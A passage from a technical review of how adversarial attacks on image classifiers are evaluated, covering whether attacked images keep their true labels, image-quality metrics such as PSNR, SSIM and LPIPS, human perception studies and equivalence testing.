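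Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 model then labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629 images. Each chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as high or low. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid, meaning that its original label still fitted, if at least two of the four chose that label or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the attacked model. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

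Dropping the invalid images changes the model's score from

7,371 / 10,000 = 73.7% to 7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.5%.

This correction can only raise the score, because it removes just the images that the model got wrong. Nobody checked whether the attack had also changed the correct labels of the 7,371 images the model got right. If it had changed 300 of those labels, dropping those images too would give 7,071 / 8,973 = 78.8%, and counting them as errors would give 7,071 / 9,273 = 76.3%. A fair check would therefore include a random sample of the model's correct answers.

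The figure of 727 is uncertain. One confident person can outvote three other raters, and there was no "none of these" option. GPT-4's instructions even stated that every image contained one of the ten classes. The voting rule and the missing option make too many images look valid, while rater error makes too few look valid. The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked images, 25% lower than on the clean versions, so they must have misread more than a tenth of the clean images too. Some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The model was 93.68% accurate on clean images, so it would have made about 632 of its 2,629 errors without an attack.

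Bartoldson and colleagues also used the ratings to estimate human accuracy on the whole test. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images the model got right, then added the average person's correct answers on the rest, about 1,675, for a total of 90.46%. They had separately trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and extrapolated from the results that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. They take the match as evidence that the attack itself limits accuracy, since neither people nor models can recover a label that is no longer visible.

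The explanation is plausible, but the close match between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. If people misread 2% of the 7,371 unaudited images, their estimated score falls to 89.0%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the attack targeted the model, so the estimate doesn't show how well people would classify images designed to fool humans.

The record has since risen only slightly, from 73.71% to 75.28%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) reached the higher figure by adding a step that suppresses small variations in the previous record holder's internal signals. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still listed this model as the most robust of the 98 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports 76.11% for a model that adds random noise to every input, but it used 9,000 images and a two-attack version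 of AutoAttack, so the figures are not directly comparable. Removing invalid images moved one model's score by 5.8 points, far more than the record's 1.57-point rise. When two models are only a point or two apart, their order could therefore depend on how many of each one's errors are on images that people would also get wrong.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing from the benchmark any image that AutoAttack can make invalid. That would be harder than deleting a fixed list of images, because AutoAttack alters each image differently for each victim model, so an image's correct label might change in attacks on some models but not others.

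Some attacks rarely change the correct label. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs altered by an attack based on geometric masks. They chose from ten classes and averaged over 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, with 25 images per level. Several models did far worse. In contrast, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience who saw two images altered within the 8/255 budget, including a house that a model now labelled a road. Given a short list of classes, the audience chose the model's labels. Because the two images were selected, they show that an attack within this budget can change the correct label, but not how often it does.

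### Images from generative models

Label checks are even more important for attacks that use generative AI, because these can redraw the whole picture. The generative benchmark compared three types of model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and reconstruct images, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones, and a diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step. The researchers tested all three on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas.

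Each generator makes an image from a latent vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the picture will contain. The attack starts with an image that the classifier gets right and creates 25 variants by making random changes to its vector. It scores each variant as

the classifier's confidence in the expected label − its highest confidence in any other label.

The attack keeps the ten variants with the lowest scores, then combines and alters them to make the next batch. The search stops when a score falls below zero, which means the classifier has assigned another label. For each generator and task, the researchers began with 100 images and discarded those the classifier already got wrong.

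Then 364 assessors from an online work platform judged the images that caused errors, with two assessors per image. An image counted as recognisable only if both assessors placed it in the task's domain. The table shows some of the results for the larger of two starting step sizes.

| Task | Generator | Misclassified | Recognisable | Original label kept |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |
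| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| House numbers | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 |

The diffusion model's attack started with 87 teddy-bear images that the classifier labelled correctly, and it caused the classifier to mislabel all of them, a success rate of 100%. Assessors recognised 82 of the resulting images as real-world objects, but only 46 (53% of the original 87) were still teddy bears. The GAN's attack on CIFAR-10 also had a 100% success rate, on 69 images. Only 22 of those were recognisable, and five (7%) kept their label. A comparison based on success rate alone would rank the two attacks equally.

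An automatic check that an image resembles the training data would miss most of the images that no longer show a teddy bear, because a clear picture of something else can pass. Cutting the starting step to one-tenth of its size did not reliably help either. With the smaller step, the diffusion model produced 86 misclassified teddy-bear images, of which 79 were recognisable and 39 kept their label. The search doubles its step whenever it stops making progress, so a small first step doesn't guarantee a small final change.

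Part of the loss may have occurred before the attack began. The GANs and diffusion models invented their starting images, and the classifier, rather than a person, confirmed that each one showed the intended class. Since assessors saw only the images that caused errors, nobody knows how many of the GAN's 69 starting images would have passed the same check. For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model still did much better than the GAN, with 37 label-preserving images to the GAN's five. (The paper describes this as up to 32 times more, but 32 is the difference between the two counts.)

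### When the label changes and the answer does not

An attack can also change the correct label while the model's answer stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues call the result an invariance-based adversarial example, because the model has failed to react to a change that matters. In the notation of Tramèr and colleagues, where O(x) is the true label of x, the original x is correctly classified and the altered x′ satisfies

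f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

with the added condition that x′ still has a recognisable label. The budget is needed because otherwise the task would be trivial. To attack a picture of an 8, one could submit any ordinary digit that the model happens to mistake for an 8.

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every pixel above 0.5 white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so small perturbations rarely have any effect and the classifier is very robust. But a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to people can become identical after this first step, so the classifier has to give them the same label.

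A second toy task shows why a test for one kind of failure can miss the other. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, and its class depends only on its L2 norm, which is 1 for class A and 1.3 for class B. The classifier ignores ten of the numbers and compares the norm of the remaining 490 with a cut-off between the two classes. It is almost 100% accurate on ordinary test data.

Suppose the 490 counted numbers of an input from class A have a norm of 0.99, so its ignored numbers have a norm of √(1² − 0.99²) = 0.14. If an attacker raises the norm of the ignored numbers to √(1.3² − 0.99²) = 0.84, the total norm becomes 1.3 and the input now belongs to class B, but the classifier still answers "A". With an input from class B, the attacker can instead shrink the counted numbers and enlarge the ignored ones, keeping the total norm at 1.3, until the classifier answers "A" even though the input still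 belongs to class B. Neither attack works on the other class.

To find invariance-based examples in MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and searched for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then changed the test digit's pixel values towards those of the training digit, within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the automated edits changed people's answer for 21% of digits and the hand edits for 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% for the automated edits and 88% for the hand edits.

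They tested these digits on a model whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test set, it would keep giving the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits altered by the program, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when people no longer see that digit in the image.

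When an alteration changed the label people gave an image, models trained to resist small changes generally matched the new label less often than an undefended model did. For few-pixel alterations, the undefended model matched it in 80% of cases, compared with 27% to 47% for the three models most robust to such changes. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the undefended model matched the new label in 54% of cases in an earlier test by Jacobsen and colleagues. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models to resist increasingly large changes, and those trained on larger changes agreed with people less often. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement, though models trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended model.

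### Why a larger budget can penalise a correct model

For an input x with correct label y, Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct label. If the perturbation budget ε is below ε*(x), a robust model should still predict y. If ε is above ε*(x), the attack can produce images whose correct label is not y, but the usual test still counts any prediction other than y as an error.

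Suppose the task is to label grey patches "dark" if their brightness is below 0.5 and "light" otherwise. The test set has a dark patch at 0.40 and a light one at 0.95, so ε* is 0.10 for the first and 0.45 for the second. One model uses the correct cut-off of 0.5, and another wrongly uses 0.7. With a budget of 0.05, both models have a robust accuracy of 100%.

With a larger budget of 0.20, an attack can raise the first patch to 0.55. The correct model now classifies it as "light", which is right, but the test counts this as an error because it still uses the label "dark". The model's robust accuracy drops to 50%. The other model still classifies the patch as "dark", so it keeps its score of 100% and ranks first, even though it mislabels every patch between 0.5 and 0.7.

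The hand-altered MNIST digits show the same effect on real data. At a budget of 0.4, people agreed on a new label for 88% of them. A model that always agreed with people would therefore score at most 12% on those digits against the original labels. A model with human judgement could not be expected to be stable enough to match the guaranteed 87% on the full test set.

Budgets for natural images are usually much smaller, but some researchers have proposed large ones. Tramèr and colleagues mention defences for CIFAR-10 designed for a budget of 32/255, although an earlier study had found that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people. Before adopting a budget, researchers can check the labels of images altered by the full amount, including some made specifically to change people's answers. Random noise is a poor substitute for such images, as the goldfinch photograph in the first section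 showed. Jacobsen and colleagues note that one budget may not suit a whole dataset, because some pairs of classes are easier to turn into each other. When given a 1, their own program always tried to turn it into a 7 or a 4.

High robust accuracy at a modest budget does not ensure agreement with people either. Reznik and colleagues used a GAN to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models disagreed, for example by labelling the same picture a lion and a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture. The four robust models matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make them disagree with another model. Their average had to be close to 50%, because whenever one model in a pair matched a person's choice, the other did not. Seventeen other robust models that were not used to make the pictures provide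 a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

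## Measuring how much an image has visibly changed

An altered image can keep its correct label and still look badly damaged. Asking people to judge every image is slow, so researchers usually estimate the visible damage with image-quality metrics, many of which come from work on image compression. Full-reference metrics compare the altered image with its original, while no-reference metrics score the altered image on its own.

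### Pixel distances and PSNR

The Lp norms (L0, L2 and L∞) are the simplest full-reference metrics. Smaller values are better, and identical images score 0. A 32-by-32 colour image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If an attack changes every value by 8/255, the L∞ distance is 0.0314 and the L2 distance is 0.0314 × √3,072 = 1.74. The same change to a 224-by-224 photograph gives an L2 distance of 12.2, so L2 distances are comparable only between images of the same size.

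The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) removes this dependence on size by averaging over all n values:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², and PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE).

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, either 1 or 255. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB). Higher is better, and identical images have an infinite PSNR. In the example, the mean squared error (MSE) is 0.00098, which gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB at either size.

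All of these measures compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. Suppose the 32-by-32 image shows a white square, 16 pixels wide, on a black background. Moving the square one pixel sideways turns one column of 16 pixels from white to black and another from black to white, so 96 values change by 1. The L∞ distance is 1, the L2 distance is √96 = 9.8 and the PSNR is only 15.1 dB. Few people would notice the move, but by every one of these measures it is far worse than changing all the values by 8/255.

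### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches instead of single pixels. For a patch x and its altered version x′,

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁)(2σₓₓ′ + C₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)].

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the two patches, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and σₓₓ′ is their covariance, which is high when both patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants, usually C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 for values from 0 to 1, prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all patches. Higher scores are better, and identical images score 1.

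If a flat grey patch has a value of 0.5 throughout, brightening every pixel by 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.998 with the original. Raising half the pixels by 8/255 and lowering the other half, in a checkerboard, gives 0.48. Both changes have the same L∞ distance, L2 distance and PSNR, but the SSIM is lower for the checkerboard because it adds a pattern to a plain surface. If the patch already has a strong texture, with a variance of 0.04 and no correlation with the checkerboard, the same checkerboard change gives an SSIM of 0.99. The higher score fits everyday experience, since noise is harder to see in a hedge than in a clear sky.

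SSIM still compares patches in the same position, so shifting the image slightly can lower the score sharply. Many programs convert the images to greyscale before computing SSIM, so they can miss a change of colour. Averaging the patch scores can also hide a small but conspicuous mark.

### LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ

Deep-feature metrics pass both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compare the network's internal signals, called features. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity):

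LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗᵢⱼ − φ′ₗᵢⱼ)‖².

At layer l of the network, the features form a grid of Hₗ by Wₗ positions, and φₗᵢⱼ is the list of features at position (i, j), rescaled to length 1. The symbol ⊙ means that each difference is multiplied by its own weight in wₗ. If one position has the features (3, 4) in the original image and (4, 3) in the altered one, rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 before averaging.

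LPIPS uses weights fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Lower scores are better, and identical images score 0. The scale depends on the network, so a paper has to name the network it used. LPIPS also inherits the network's weaknesses, so its score can rise after a change that people can't see and stay nearly the same after a visible one.

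DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also compares features, using formulas much like SSIM's. It measures texture by comparing the average strength of each feature across the image, and structure by comparing how closely the two images' feature maps vary together. A lower score is better. Replacing one stretch of grass with another has little effect on the DISTS score but would greatly lower the PSNR. For the same reason, DISTS can miss a change of detail within a texture.

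TOPIQ predicts the quality rating people would give an image. Its network first identifies what the image shows, then uses this to estimate where blur, noise and other distortions matter most. Higher scores mean better predicted quality. TOPIQ has full-reference and no-reference versions, and a paper should state which it used. Because TOPIQ was trained on ratings of ordinary distortions, its scores are less reliable for unfamiliar ones such as adversarial patterns.

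### NIQE and BRISQUE

NIQE and BRISQUE score an image without comparing it to the original. Both subtract the local average from each pixel and divide by the local contrast. In undamaged photographs these values follow a fairly regular distribution, which noise, blur and compression disturb. NIQE measures how much an image's statistics differ from those of a collection of good photographs. BRISQUE feeds similar statistics into a model fitted to human ratings of distorted photographs. For both metrics, a lower score means better image quality.

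Neither score measures whether the attack has changed what the picture contains. A sharp photograph of a cat gets a good score even if the original showed a dog. Genuine photographs may also get bad scores if they are grainy. The standard version of NIQE works on patches of 96 by 96 pixels, so it isn't suited to 32-by-32 images.

### Why a small distance does not guarantee similarity

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, examined whether a small Lp distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. To show that it isn't necessary, they used two 32-by-32 photographs, of a dog and a horse, that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly to fool a classifier. The altered photographs looked similar to the originals, but their L2 distances from the originals were at least 15.83, which corresponds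 to a PSNR below 11 dB. SSIM was little better, at 0.36 between the original and altered horse.

To test whether a small distance is enough, they asked 399 people to label pictures. Some saw originals, some saw pictures altered to fool only a classifier, and others saw pictures altered by a similar amount to fool people too. The table shows how often people gave the original picture's correct label.

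| Distance from the original | Originals | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L0: 4% to 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

An L2 distance of 6 on these images always gives a PSNR of 19.3 dB, so PSNR was the same for the pictures that people labelled correctly 89% of the time and those they labelled correctly 57% of the time. SSIM differed between the two sets because Sharif and colleagues had started one from high-SSIM images and the other from low-SSIM images. But they also found pairs for which SSIM was misleading. Swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig gave an SSIM of 0.95, while adding noise to the original photograph gave 0.87.

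The L∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the experiment doesn't show that the usual budget allows equally drastic changes. The test can also miss visible changes, because people can give the same label to a clean image of a dog and a visibly noisy one.

### How often people notice

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 participants whether pictures had been altered. Each participant saw 50 pictures of birds, ten original photographs and four altered versions of each, with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants nearly always missed the smallest changes. They noticed most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, a budget that many papers treat as imperceptible.

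Four-fifths of the pictures were altered, so someone who always answered "altered" would have detected every attack. The poor results at 1/255 show that participants weren't doing this. But they had seen examples of altered pictures beforehand, knew what to look for and saw the clean version of each bird during the test, so they probably noticed more than someone scrolling past one photograph would.

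The survey *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared such judgements with metrics on a larger scale. It covered 20 attacks in 23 settings, six image collections and 24 metrics. Half of the attacks were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the model so that a trigger, such as a small patch, later causes a chosen mistake. Computer-science students gave 30,369 judgements under three conditions. (A trial on a paid crowdwork site had produced nearly random answers.)

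| What participants could compare with | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Three other clean images from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that people unfamiliar with a collection are not easier to fool. However, participants with nothing to compare against were also more suspicious of clean images. The gap between the two columns falls from 50 points to 44, so these participants were slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones.

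The usefulness of a metric depended heavily on what viewers could compare. The next table shows how closely several metrics' rankings of the attacks matched the rankings by detection rate. The figures are Spearman correlations without their signs, so 1 means the same order (or exactly the reverse, for metrics where higher is better) and 0 means no relation. SAM, the spectral angle mapper, measures the angle between the original and altered colours, treated as vectors.

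| Metric | Original alongside | Other clean images | No comparison | Noise attacks only, other clean images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

When people could see the original image alongside the altered one, even PSNR ranked the attacks much as they did. When they couldn't, LPIPS and SAM matched their judgments best, but the correlations were only moderate. For attacks that spread noise over the whole picture, most of these metrics again matched people's judgments well. L∞ was useless for those attacks, probably because many of them use the same budget. These correlations are for whole attacks, so they don't establish that a metric can predict whether someone will notice the change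 in a particular image.

An attack that applied an Instagram filter had the worst PSNR of all, 12.6 dB. Participants noticed the change 98.6% of the time when they saw the image beside the original, but flagged it only 33% to 39% of the time without the original. Full-reference metrics such as PSNR measure how much an image has changed, which may matter little to someone who never sees the original.

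The metrics also gave similar results on all six collections, but people's judgments varied. Participants found noise easier to spot on synthetic digits with clean backgrounds than in busy ImageNet photographs. The same score can therefore mean a visible change in one collection and a nearly invisible one in another.

### Different damage within the same budget

Attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible they are. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on one model and use them against another. The baseline was PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeatedly follows the gradient and trims the result to fit the budget. Every attack had an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives some of the results on ImageNet, with success measured on the network DenseNet-121.

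| Attack | Success | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD (baseline) | 79.6% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| DI (randomly resizes the image at each step) | 99.0% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 |
| MI (adds momentum to the gradient steps) | 85.7% | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 |
| RFA (uses a robust model to build the examples) | 77.7% | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.226 |
| CDA (trains a network to produce perturbations) | 99.2% | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 |

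An attack that changed every value by the full 16 steps would have a PSNR of 20 log₁₀(255/16) = 24.0 dB, and CDA comes close to this limit. PGD leaves part of its budget unused, so its score corresponds to a typical change of about 10 steps. The L∞ distance doesn't reflect this difference between the two attacks.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks which transfer better tend to be more visible. Nearly all 23 attacks scored worse than PGD on the metrics they used, and those that train a generative network were among the most successful and the most visible. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since DI's success rate was almost 20 points higher than PGD's with practically the same PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

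The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. RFA had the best SSIM of any attack tested and the second-worst PSNR. Its perturbations are smooth, so they leave edges and textures fairly intact while changing many pixels by a large amount. A paper that reported only one of these metrics could make RFA look excellent or poor.

In a user study, ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples judged 3,000 pairs of altered images. They also rated the generating-network attacks lowest. The pairs came from only ten original photographs, so the study provides little evidence of how the results vary with the picture.

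An attack's stealth depends on how hard it is to identify from its images, as well as on how visible its changes are to people. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the 24 attacks had produced an image, and it was right 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. Some attacks could also be identified from the victim model's mistakes. For example, the model labelled almost all of CDA's images "harp".

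### What recent papers report

Many newer attacks edit or regenerate an image without a pixel budget, which makes the choice of metrics more important. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) presents an attack that repeatedly queries the victim model while a diffusion model redraws the picture. It cut the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest transfer attack. The main comparison measures image quality only by FID, which compares whole collections of images. Lower FID is better, and unaltered images score 57.8. The new attack scored 59.6 and the transfer attack 72.0. These scores support a claim about the collection as a whole, but don't show how many individual pictures look damaged.

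The supplement also reports LPIPS and SSIM. With ResNet-50 as the victim model, one variant of the attack steers the image towards the model's second most likely label, while another searches for a small change to the diffusion model's text prompt. The first variant degrades the image more on both metrics, with an LPIPS of 0.133 against 0.112 and an SSIM of 0.664 against 0.683. Its FID is also worse, so this conclusion is fairly safe for ResNet-50.

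The diffusion attack's 0.112 is lower than the 0.175 for PGD in the transfer comparison, but this is weak evidence that the diffusion attack is less visible. The two papers used different pictures, and LPIPS also varies with image size and the network used to compute it. The low SSIM is hard to interpret too, because passing the picture through the diffusion model probably accounts for some of the reduction. Running the same process with the attack switched off would show how much.

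*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, September 2026) describes an attack that uses written editing instructions to change a photograph's background, weather or surface materials. Replacing a sunny street with a snowy one sharply lowers the PSNR even if the result looks natural. The attack instead uses a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, to judge whether the edit is plausible and the main subject is still the same. If either condition fails, the search continues.

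This check is a sensible part of the attack, but it isn't independent evidence that the images look natural, because the attack returns only images that pass it. The language model that does the checking also proposes the edits, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

### When the attack optimises the metric

The same problem arises with any metric that an attack uses as its objective. Suppose an attack produces 100 candidate images that look equally damaged, and their LPIPS scores average 0.20, with random errors of standard deviation 0.03. If the attack keeps the lowest-scoring candidate, its score will typically be about 0.12, even though it looks no better than the rest. An attack can exploit these errors more thoroughly by following the metric's gradient than by picking from a fixed set.

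When Sharif and colleagues made L∞ images meant to fool only the classifier, they raised the images' SSIM after every step. People's accuracy on these images still fell from 91% to 79%. Raising SSIM may have helped, but it didn't make the changes imperceptible.

Simple metrics can miss visible changes even in images that weren't designed to fool them. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, an attack that put a black-and-white square in the corner of each image had an average SSIM of 0.953, almost the same as PGD's 0.957. But participants comparing images side by side noticed patch attacks 92.7% of the time on average, against 62.0% for noise-based attacks like PGD. Deep-feature metrics are also vulnerable to deliberate attack because they are neural networks. The methods used to fool a classifier can also be used to search for a visibly damaged image with a low LPIPS, or an invisible change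 with a high one.

### Choosing a small set in advance

It is better to choose a few metrics before seeing any results and report all of them, because a researcher who computes 24 and reports the best three can make many attacks look good. For attacks with a pixel budget, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are a reasonable set to report alongside the budget. L2 and MSE would add almost nothing, since PSNR is calculated from the same squared differences.

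LPIPS or DISTS can measure the size of the edit in recoloured or regenerated images, and a no-reference score can help find blur and noise. Neither can establish that a person would accept the image as genuine. Full-reference metrics such as LPIPS and DISTS don't apply if an attack creates its images from scratch, because there is no original to compare them with.

The plan should also specify the software version, the network behind LPIPS, the image size and any pass mark. If an attack uses one of the metrics to guide its search or select its results, the evaluation must use a different one. Like success rates, all scores should be computed from the saved images, whose pixel values are whole numbers.

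Each attack should start from the same original images. Even then, an attack that succeeds only on easy images, which need small changes, will look better on its average score over successful examples than an attack that also succeeds on hard images. Comparing only the images on which both attacks succeed avoids this problem, as long as the success rates are also reported. Averages should also be accompanied by a measure of the worst cases. If 90 images have an LPIPS of 0.02 and ten have 0.50, the average is only 0.068, even though one image in ten has changed severely.

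Requiring an image to pass several metrics catches more bad examples, but it also rejects more good ones. The slightly shifted horse would fail a strict SSIM limit however well it did on the others. Accepting an image that passes any one metric lets in more bad examples, such as the face swap, which would pass on SSIM alone. A pass mark therefore needs testing against human judgements on the same kind of images.

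## Asking people whether images look real

Researchers check image-quality metrics against human judgements, but those judgements depend on how the study is run. An attack can seem imperceptible because participants compared it with more visible attacks, or because the study didn't measure how often they mistake real photographs for altered ones.

### Forced choices

An early example is *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), an attack on face recognition that edits one feature of a portrait, such as hair colour. Participants saw the original photograph and the altered version side by side for two seconds, then chose the one that looked more reasonable. If people can't tell the two apart, they should choose the altered image about 50% of the time. In a study with 77 people and 2,620 choices, they chose it 39.1% of the time, compared with 30.3% for images from the Carlini–Wagner attack.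 In a less demanding setting, they chose the *SemanticAdv* image 45.4% of the time, which Qiu and colleagues describe as very close to random guessing.

The study supports the claim that people preferred the new attack's images to Carlini–Wagner's, but not the claim that the images pass as unaltered. Even 45.4% is below 50% by more than the reported 1.96-point margin of error, and the researchers had not decided beforehand what shortfall would be small enough to ignore. The average also doesn't show how the visible flaws are distributed across images. If 78% of the altered images were indistinguishable from their originals and people always rejected the other 22%, they would choose the altered image 39% of the time, but they might also do so if every altered image looked slightly wrong.

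A forced choice also gives a confident answer the same weight as a guess. And it has people pick the better of two portraits, whereas most people who encounter an adversarial image would have to decide whether a single portrait is genuine. Qiu and colleagues limited each person to 50 trials, but they mention no checks of attention or colour vision.

Newer studies have similar problems. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. All 40 were adversarial, ten from each of four attacks. Participants picked 84% of the images from the most noticeable attack and about 30% from each of the two least noticeable. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, the obvious images used up many of the choices. The 30% figure therefore shows that those two attacks were less noticeable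 than the others, but doesn't measure how often people would detect them.

Asking about one image at a time avoids this, as long as the study includes clean images. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people answered "original or modified?" for single images. They judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, but only 57.0% of the images from an attack called DiffAttack. Without the clean images, 57.0% might have seemed like a good result, because guessing would give 50%. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), 72 people gave one of the two worst ratings to 34.5% of a new attack's images, compared with 61.1% and 74.1% for two rival attacks. They gave those ratings to only 7.4% of the originals.

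### Screening participants and collecting ratings

SCOOTER, the framework by Fazlija and colleagues, addresses most of these weaknesses. It uses Prolific, a website that pays participants in online studies, to recruit fluent English speakers who say they are not colour-blind. They then take a colour-vision test with five images, four containing a digit made of coloured dots and one containing no digit. A single mistake disqualifies them. Many attacks only change colours, so colour-blind participants could make these attacks seem less visible than they are.

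Participants next get an explanation of common edits, such as filters, recolouring, noise and sharpened edges. They are also told that the real photographs date from the early 2000s and may look yellowish or unclear. They must then identify the edited image in at least five of six practice pairs. The researchers made the practice edits by hand in an ordinary photo editor, so that nobody would learn to recognise a particular attack.

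In the main part, each person rates 106 images one at a time: 50 real photographs, 50 images from one attack and six attention checks. The scale runs from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). The software draws the images at random, so a participant may see an altered picture without seeing its original. Three of the attention checks are badly corrupted photographs, and the other three contain written instructions to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two or more is excluded.

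Screening removes many people. Of 128 invited to the first study, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, five failed the attention checks, and another 16 quit early or had technical problems, leaving 74. Some people failed the colour test because they never chose "I don't see a digit", so the test probably caught careless people as well as colour-blind ones. The comprehension threshold seems to matter little. In one study, adding seven people who got only four of the six pairs right moved the altered images' average rating from −1.674 to −1.650.

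A study with 50 participants collects 2,500 ratings of altered images and 2,500 of real ones. These ratings are not independent, because some participants are more suspicious than others and some images look odder than others. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that accounts for both kinds of variation. Treating every rating as independent would usually make the results look more precise than they are.

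### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose real photographs have an average rating of 0.90 and altered images 0.82, a gap of 0.08. An ordinary significance test calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true gap were zero. If the p-value is below 0.05, researchers usually conclude that people can tell the two groups apart. A higher p-value does not show that people can't. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that the true gap might be negligible, or the study might be too small or too noisy to detect it.

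Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", nearly always because a test had been non-significant. For adversarial examples, this mistake gives researchers an incentive to run smaller, sloppier studies, which are more likely to find "no significant difference".

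No test can prove that the gap is exactly zero, but a study can show that it is too small to matter. Researchers first choose a margin Δ, the largest gap they would treat as negligible. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) then tests two assumptions, that the true gap is at least Δ and that it is at most −Δ. If the data contradict both, the gap must lie between −Δ and Δ. For an observed gap d with standard error SE, which measures how much d would typically vary if researchers repeated the study, the two test statistics are

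t_L = (d + Δ) / SE and t_U = (d − Δ) / SE.

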